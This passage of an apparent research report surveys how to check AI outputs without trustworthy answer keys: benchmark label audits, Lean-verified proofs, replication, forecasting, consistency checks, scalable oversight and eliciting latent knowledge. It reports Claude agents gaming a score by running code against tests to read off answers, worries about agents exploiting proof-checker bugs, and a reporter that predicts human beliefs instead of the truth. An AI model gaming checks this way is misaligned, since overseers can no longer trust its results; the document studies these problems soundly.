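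Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, some of them on its Qwen models, two of which they tested. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, the one in their main results table, gained 8.2 points overall, about as much as its competitors, so the revisions don't seem to have favoured it.

### Re-auditing three older datasets

Huang and colleagues used their verifier, DeepFact-Eval, to look for errors in three older sets of human labels. They compared its verdicts with the labels and asked people to review only the disagreements:

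| Dataset | Claims tested | Disagreements | Accuracy before review | Estimated accuracy after review |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SciFact | 188 | 29 | 84.6% | 94.7% |
| Factcheck-Bench | 200 | 36 | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| ExpertQA | 200 | 90 | 55.0% | not given |

Reviewers found that the abstract did not support the label in 12 of the 29 SciFact disagreements. For example, SciFact labels it false that bone marrow cells contribute to adult macrophages, a type of immune cell. The abstract describes little contribution in one particular setting, but the claim is general and, according to the reviewers, true. The other 17 disagreements are the disputed labels discussed earlier, which experts judged without knowing which explanation came from the verifier.

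The 94.7% estimate counts the verifier as right in all 12 cases where the evidence didn't support the label. But a lack of support for one label doesn't prove that the opposite label is correct. If the verifier were wrong on all 12, its accuracy would be about 88%, and if the evaluators dropped those claims, it would be about 94%. The published estimate is therefore reasonable, but it depends on how the evaluators treat labels without good evidence.

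The Factcheck-Bench estimate is harder to follow. Huang and colleagues attribute 32 of the 36 disagreements to problems with the labels. Counting all 32 in the verifier's favour would give an accuracy of 98%, but they report 93% and don't explain the difference. They may have withheld credit for some vague claims, such as one that China's Olympic success has been "remarkable" since the 1980s. The verifier's developers did this review themselves, so it is weaker evidence than a review by outsiders.

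The verifier disagreed with ExpertQA's labels 90 times, more than with any other dataset's. Fourteen of these disagreements involved sentences that made no checkable claim, such as a suggestion that the user narrow the question. Experts reviewed 30 of the other 76 without seeing either label, and sided with the verifier on 28. For instance, the claim that an in-memory database never saves data to disk is labeled correct in the dataset, although many such databases do. If experts sided with the verifier at the same rate on all 76, and the evaluators dropped the 14 uncheckable sentences, the verifier's accuracy would be about 97%.

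That would be a large reversal from 55%, but ExpertQA's labels are probably better overall than this suggests. Huang and colleagues tested equal numbers of "definitely correct" and "definitely incorrect" claims, although ExpertQA has far more of the first. Accidental mislabels make up a larger share of a rare label, so equal sampling probably exaggerated the error rate. The reviewers could also use language models, which might have led them to the same conclusions as the verifier.

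### Why checking only disagreements can't lower a score

Reviewers check only the claims on which the model disagrees with the answer key, so a review can raise the model's score but can't lower it. Every disagreement counts against the model before the review. The score stays the same if the reviewer upholds the key, and rises if the reviewer changes the key to match the model or drops the claim as too vague.

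Even random decisions would have raised the scores in the table substantially. If reviewers had settled each disagreement by tossing a coin, the verifier's expected accuracy would have risen from 84.6% to 92.3% on SciFact and from 82% to 91% on Factcheck-Bench. So the size of the increase is little evidence that the original labels were wrong. Individual cases, such as an abstract that plainly doesn't support its label, are better evidence.

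A perfect review of the disagreements still overstates the model's accuracy. The model gets credit for every claim it got right and every mistake it shares with the key, so its final score is $m+x$. The score of the 90% model that shares 50 mistakes with the key would rise from 90% to 95%. The score of the 98% model with independent mistakes would rise from 88.4% to 98.2%, so the review would at least rank the two models correctly. But a model that repeated every error in the key would keep its score of 100%, because there would be no disagreements to review.

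Zhai and colleagues avoided this problem by having experts review every question, including those that models answered correctly. They also did not accept agreement between models as proof that an answer was right. Rewarding people for reporting errors is less thorough, because they probably look most closely at questions where a strong model disagrees with the key.

### Checking a sample of the agreements

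A remedy that takes less work is to check a random sample of the claims on which the model and the key agree. The reviewers should see neither label, and the organisers should mix in disputed claims so that reviewers can't guess which are which. If a reviewer disagrees with the model and the key, a second person should compare the evidence, because the reviewer may be wrong.

If 3% of the agreed labels are wrong, a sample of 100 contains three errors on average. The chance that it contains none is

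$$0.97^{100}\approx 0.048$$

A sample of 100 would therefore include at least one shared error about 95% of the time, but it would be too small to measure the error rate precisely. Finding three errors is consistent with a true rate from 0.6% to 8.5%, and measuring a 3% rate to within one percentage point would take about 1,100 claims.

These figures hold only if reviewers recognise every error. The specialists in Huang and colleagues' main study caught between 53% and 72% of planted errors when they worked alone. Reviewers who catch 60% would find 1.8 of the three errors on average, and none in 16% of samples. The organisers can estimate the catch rate by including claims whose answers they already know, then adjust the result for missed errors.

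Even a low rate of shared errors can change the conclusion. DeepFact-Eval agreed with the SciFact labels on 159 claims. If 3% of those labels were wrong, about five more of its verdicts would be mistakes, and its estimated accuracy would fall from 94.7% to about 92%. The rate might well be higher. In the first audit round of Huang and colleagues' main study, 20% of the known-answer claims on which the specialist and the agent agreed had the wrong label, although planted errors made those claims unusually hard.

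### Keeping versions of an answer key

If organisers correct a key without recording the changes, two scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable. DeepSeek's score on Humanity's Last Exam was 24.9% or 36.4% depending on the version of the key. Organisers therefore need to number and date each version and, for each changed label, record the old value, the evidence for the change, and who proposed and approved it. If they also keep the models' original answers, they can rescore every model whenever the key changes. If they change a question, they need to run the models again.

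Zhai and colleagues record whether they changed the problem, the explanation or the answer. The exam's organisers plan to keep the original questions available and to regularly correct and extend a separate edition, HLE-Rolling.

Huang and colleagues tie every DeepFact-Bench result to a version of the benchmark and log changes. To limit costs, they plan to open a new round of Audit-then-Score only when a verifier beats the current key on the known-answer claims. In each round, a model challenges labels before being scored against them. Experts will re-audit the key after more than 5% of its verdicts (about 47 of 944) have changed.

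Experts' verdicts also shift without new evidence. About a month after the main study, the specialists relabelled the ordinary claims while looking at all the agents' earlier verdicts and reasons, and gave the same label as before 92.7% of the time. A difference of two or three points between versions could therefore come from reviewers changing their minds.

Revising a key with a model's help can also give that model an unfair advantage. Suppose that two models and the original key are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, so both models score 82%. Reviewers then correctly settle every disagreement between the key and the first model, but they don't use the second model to find errors. The only errors left in the key are ones that the first model also made, so the first model now scores 91.0% and the second scores 89.2%, although they are equally accurate.

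Something similar may have happened on DeepFact-Bench, whose labels DeepFact-Eval helped to revise. GPT-Researcher and the systems based on search snippets were not used to challenge those labels, because none did better than DeepFact-Eval on the known-answer claims. This requirement saves expert time, but a less accurate verifier can still find errors in the answer key that a more accurate one also makes.

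Using every ranked model to look for errors in the key would remove most of this advantage. In the example with two equal models, this would leave only about one wrong label in 1,000, and both models would score 90.1%. If that is too expensive, the organisers can set aside a random part of the benchmark and have experts check it without using any model. If a model leads only on the part it helped to revise, the revisions probably caused its lead.

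## Standards of correctness that do not rest on a human label

Correcting an answer key works as long as somebody can judge the claims in it. When nobody available can follow a proof, or no study has tested a causal claim, another reviewer only adds another opinion. A computer check, an experiment or a later event can sometimes settle the claim instead, but people still have to decide whether the test matches what the model claimed.

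### Proofs that a computer checks

A formal proof splits an argument into steps so small that a program can check each one against the rules of logic. Writing one used to take years. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, puts the work on the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, at about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic's AI agents produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof is 13 million lines of Lean, the proof-checking language most popular with mathematicians. Nobody could review that much code line by line, and nobody has to, because a program can check every step.

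A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which limits how far the number of primes can differ from its predicted value, followed in November. The mathematician Levent Alpöge produced it with the help of Anthropic's model Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that no paper explaining the argument came with it.

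A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two programs confirmed that the theorem it proves is identical to Mathlib's statement, and several proof checkers accepted the full proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also found that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out the possibility that the proof assumes the hypothesis as an extra axiom.

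The proof checker might have a bug. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people worried an agent would exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner hasn't seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. The usual protection is to run several independently written checkers, since a false proof would have to get past all of them. Breitner's checker, con-leche, goes further and comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it can't accept a false proof.

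### Whether the theorem is the one people meant

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its readers think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which $a^n+b^n\neq c^n$ for all natural numbers with $n\geq 3$. This version is false, though it looks right, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and $0^3+0^3=0^3$.

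This mistake would show up when every attempt at a proof failed. A mistake that makes the statement too easy is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of it. If someone had typed the condition as "$n\geq 3$ and $n<3$", no number would satisfy it, and the theorem would be trivially true.

How much people have to read to rule this out varies widely. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by a model, one of which proves a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that that result's formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function involved. The company Axiom's formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a vast theorem in algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most intricate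 definitions carefully. The strongest evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

Lean code may also prove less than the paper it accompanies. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of the 290 results in OpenAI's release (13%) doesn't state the paper's main theorem. In one of these papers, the argument covers all of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the code proves only Corollary 5.4.

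In December 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing a space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof covers one such space, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The accompanying papers also argue that infinitely many exist, which the Lean proof doesn't cover. The Lean proof takes a different route from the lead paper, so it confirms that paper's conclusion but not its argument. An annotator could mark the claim that the conjecture is false as supported, but would need a topologist to check the claim about infinitely many spaces.

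Formalisation can also correct the human literature. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Axiom found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers while formalising the classification. But Lean code is not enough by itself to establish correctness. The same article says that Meta's attempt to formalise 26 textbooks, six months earlier, was full of errors.

Formal proof works for mathematics, and for software once someone has specified exactly what the program should do. It helps little with the manure sentence. Lean could prove that if groundwater flows as a certain model describes, septic tanks supply most of the resistance genes, but a hydrologist would still have to judge whether groundwater flows that way.

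### Correct work that its authors don't understand

A proof can be correct even if its authors can't explain it. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027 partly for this reason. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* warns that AI tools make it much easier for people to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding them. Such authors might be unable to answer basic questions about their own result. The two previous conferences each received about 800 submissions, and STOC lists 1,665 for 2027.

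An author may now appear on at most five papers, and the organisers publish every submission with its authors' names. STOC also requires a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the work. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, AI may help with the slides, but the author must give the talk, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. The video tests whether the authors understand their result. It can't correct an error or supply a missing proof, so the result's correctness depends entirely on the paper.

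Understanding still matters to anyone checking a model's report. Someone who knows why a theorem holds can tell whether it still holds when its conditions change, and a report might easily apply a theorem where its conditions aren't met. Lean would detect this error only if someone formalised the application too.

### Repeating the analysis or the experiment

For claims about data, the nearest equivalent to running a proof checker is to repeat the analysis. Kosmos, from FutureHouse's commercial spin-off Edison Scientific, is a system that takes a dataset and a research goal, then alternates between analysing data and searching the literature for up to 12 hours. Each statement in its final report links to the code or the paper behind it. Mitchener and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, had independent scientists check 102 statements from three reports. They tried to reproduce the results of data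 analyses, compared statements about the literature with published research, and judged whether the interpretations that combined several findings were sound. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Type of statement | Checked | Accurate | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Data analysis | 55 | 47 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 28 | 23 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis | 19 | 11 | 57.9% |
| All | 102 | 81 | 79.4% |

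With only 19 synthesis statements, their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%, but it is probably lower than that of the data analyses. This is awkward for evaluators because Kosmos did worst on the statements whose verification depended most on opinion. A scientist can check a correlation by running code, but deciding whether several results together support a mechanism requires the same kind of expert judgement as any other label.

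Repeating an analysis can't reveal a problem with the data. If Lindqvist and Okafor's treated fields happened to lie closer to a sewage outlet, every competent re-analysis would still give 3.2. Detecting the problem would take new measurements, ideally with manure assigned to fields at random.

New data can overturn a well-supported label. The Open Science Collaboration (2015), in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, repeated 100 published studies. The original studies reported a statistically significant effect in 97% of cases, but the repeats found one in only 36%. An annotator working from the original papers would have labelled nearly all of the effects as supported.

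A failed replication doesn't prove the original was wrong. Suppose 50 of 100 claimed effects are real, and each new study has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of appearing to detect a false one. About 10 real effects and 47 or 48 false ones will fail to replicate, so about 17% of the failed replications will be of real effects. Someone has to judge whether the new study was large enough and tested the same claim.

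Researchers could stop manure spreading around a randomly chosen half of the wells and compare the two groups after two years. This would test the disputed inference directly, but it would cost far more than even the most expensive annotation, and a hydrologist would have to judge whether two years is long enough for old contamination to clear.

### Waiting for the answer

Three of the seven discoveries that Mitchener and colleagues highlight matched results in preprints or unpublished manuscripts that Kosmos had not read during its run. Human researchers had already done the work, so these discoveries could be checked against their results without relying on anyone's opinion of the report. Forecasting tests use the same kind of check for questions whose answers nobody knows yet.

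On ForecastBench, introduced by Karger, Bastani and colleagues in 2024, models and people give probabilities for future events and are scored once the outcomes are known. Nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are due, so the answers can't leak into a model's training data or search results. The usual measure is the Brier score, described earlier for annotators' stated probabilities.

The method can work for scientific findings too. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) reports a test in which models and specialists chose between two versions of a study's abstract, one with the actual results and one with altered results. Models chose the actual results 81.4% of the time and specialists 63.4%. The experimental results were therefore a better answer key than the specialists' opinions would have been. Because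 the studies had already been published, the researchers checked whether the models had memorised them and found no sign that they had. Having models make their predictions before an experiment is run avoids that doubt.

A single outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives an 80% probability should still fail to happen one time in five. Even for yes-or-no predictions, an evaluator would need about 150 independent outcomes to reliably distinguish a forecaster who is right 80% of the time from one who is right 70% of the time. The outcomes must come from separate events, because 150 predictions about one river basin could all fail for the same reason.

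To check a claim against a future outcome, people have to turn it into an observable prediction. For example, "manure is the main route by which the gene reaches these wells" might become "if the county bans manure spreading next year, the gene count in these wells will fall by more than half within three years". A hydrologist could object that the count might fall because the county also repaired its sewers. Claims about the distant past, or about what would have happened under a different policy, may have no future outcome that could settle them.

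### What a contradiction proves

A consistency test involves asking a model related questions and checking whether its answers can all be right. It can reveal errors without an answer key or waiting for an outcome. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied this method to chess, among other tasks. They found that a program far stronger than any human player sometimes gave very different winning chances to a position and its mirror image, even though the two were equivalent. This showed that at least one evaluation was wrong, even without knowing which.

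Suppose a model puts the probability that manure is the main route to the wells at 0.7. Asked separately about septic tanks, it answers 0.5. There can be only one main route, so the two probabilities can't add up to more than 1. Lowering each by 0.1 gives 0.6 and 0.4, and this improves the total squared error whatever the truth is:

| The main route is | Error with 0.7 and 0.5 | Error with 0.6 and 0.4 |
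|---|---:|---:|
| Manure | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Septic tanks | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Something else | 0.74 | 0.52 |

The original answers are therefore faulty whether or not anyone samples the wells. But the corrected pair may also be badly wrong. A model that answered 0.95 for manure and 0.05 for septic tanks would pass the test even if every gene came from a septic tank.

Inconsistency can still be a useful warning sign. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues found that models with more consistent forecasts tended to get better Brier scores once the answers were known. This relationship might not hold if developers trained models to pass the consistency test, because a model can become consistent by repeating one mistake everywhere. Evaluators must also check that answers really conflict, since "main route" could mean the largest source of genes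 in one answer and the most common source across wells in another.

### Tests with a weaker judge

Researchers can study how well people supervise a model that knows more than they do by having non-experts supervise it on questions that specialists can answer. They hide the specialists' answers from the non-experts, then use those answers to measure how well the supervision worked. Cotra proposed this approach in 2021, and it became known as sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the non-experts and that of the experts.

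*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early version of this design. Participants answered exam questions from specialised subjects and questions about long passages that they didn't have time to read in full. They could talk to a chatbot that often made mistakes. With its help, they did substantially better than either they or the chatbot did alone. Several of the debate and critique experiments described earlier use the same design, with a hidden passage or answer key in place of the specialists.

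Weak-to-strong training replaces the human judge with a small model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, including its mistakes. They measured how much of the gap between the two models' abilities GPT-4 recovered:

$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{teacher}}$$

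Here the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy when trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

That was roughly the typical result on language tasks. Where the gap between teacher and student was widest, plain training recovered about 25% of it. Also rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even where it disagreed with the teacher, raised this to nearly 80%. Plain training recovered only about 10% on the task of predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, which is closer to how developers train assistants.

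A student model can outperform its teacher because it already has relevant knowledge from earlier training and because random mistakes in the teacher's labels are hard to learn. Systematic mistakes are easier to learn, and Burns, Izmailov and colleagues warn that human errors may be especially easy for a model to imitate because its training text is full of human reasoning. That text doesn't contain the odd mistakes a small model makes, so an experiment that uses a small model as the teacher may overstate how well the method would work with human labels.

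Later results have been mixed. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, measured how often a weaker model could oversee a stronger one in four games. When the stronger model was 400 Elo points ahead in general ability, oversight succeeded in 52% of debates but only 9% to 14% of the time in the other three games, which included finding a backdoor hidden in code. In chess, a gap of that size would mean that the stronger player wins about ten times as often as the weaker one. A supervision method's success on one task evidently does not reliably predict its success on another.

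*Automated Alignment Researchers* describes a 2026 experiment in which Anthropic had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 search for better weak-to-strong training methods. Two people had recovered 23% of the performance gap between two small models after a week's work, while the agents recovered 97%. The agents' best method recovered 94% on new mathematics tasks but 47% on coding tasks, and it gave no significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model. Some agents also tried to game the score, for instance by running code against tests to read off the right answers. The researchers could catch this because they had an answer key. Without one, a supervision method that exploits a flaw in the test could look like real progress.

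### Knowing the truth and predicting the label

Where no proof, experiment or answer key is available, developers might hope to ask the model what it knows. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why this is hard, using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The system's internal predictions take account of the theft, but a person watching the video still sees a diamond. Developers want to train a part of the system, called the reporter, to answer "Is the diamond still there?"

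"Knows" here means only that the information is in the model's internal state and affects its predictions. A reporter could learn to translate that information into an answer, or it could learn to predict what a person looking at the same evidence would believe. The developers want a reporter that translates, but human labels can't ensure they get one.

Suppose that people label 10,000 cases and get 200 wrong, while the model knows the truth in all of them. A reporter that translates the model's knowledge matches 9,800 labels, while one that predicts what the labellers believe matches all 10,000, so training favours the second. If the developers keep only the cases in which they are sure the labels are right, both reporters match every label and the data favours neither. A million more labels of the same kind would not distinguish them, because the reporters differ only where the labellers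 are wrong.

The same problem could arise with the wells. A model might have worked out from sewer maps and water samples that a cracked pipe is to blame, while the specialists who label its answers have read only about manure. A reporter trained on their labels could learn to answer "manure" because that answer scores well, without any intention to deceive.

One proposal is to train the reporter in a way that favours simple or fast answers, in the hope that translating the model's knowledge takes less computation or a simpler procedure than simulating a person. Christiano and colleagues object that translation could be the harder task, because a powerful model may represent the world in concepts very unlike ours, while a model trained on human text already has a detailed representation of human beliefs. AI assistance would correct some of the labellers' mistakes, but not in cases that are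 still beyond them. Checking many answers for consistency isn't enough either, because a person's false picture of the vault can be consistent.

Other researchers have tried to read the model's internal activity directly, without the reporter. Burns, Ye and colleagues did this without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They searched for a pattern that behaves like truth, in that a statement and its negation get probabilities adding up to 1. Yes-or-no answers based on this pattern were slightly more accurate than the models' own outputs.

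However, many patterns other than truth have this property. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, added one of two random words to the end of each text, and the method often detected which word was there instead of whether the statement was true. When the text included the opinion of a character called Alice, the method could detect her opinion instead. This is close to the original worry that a method would learn the labeller's opinion.

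Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) got more encouraging results in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. They trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a prompt. A simple classifier that read the models' internal activity could usually recover the right answer anyway. By a standard measure of how well it separated true from false, it recovered 89% of the gap between prompts with and without Bob, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train it. The 75% figure matters more because developers will have reliable labels only for easier questions. But the researchers deliberately trained these errors into models that had learned the right answers for other prompts. If a model has instead learned a mistake from the same textbooks as people, it may not contain a correct answer to recover.

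*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, describes a way to train a model without human labels. A program searches for labels that don't contradict each other and that the model can easily predict from one another, then trains the model on them. On tests of mathematics and common misconceptions, this worked about as well as training on correct labels. It also worked for guessing an author's gender from a blog post, which the models did better than people. But the method only brings out concepts already prominent in the model, and it failed on an arbitrary preference that the researchers had made up. The concept "true" may not be more prominent in a model than "what most people believe".

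Unlike ordinary labels, proofs, experiments and later outcomes can provide cases in which people were wrong and the right answer is now known. Developers could collect cases in which hydrologists blamed a well's contamination on manure before a dye test revealed a leaking sewer, and show the model only the evidence from before the test. These cases would rule out a reporter that copied the hydrologists' beliefs, but not one that predicted what people would conclude *after* a dye test. The second reporter would be wrong only where the test misleads or where nobody can run one.
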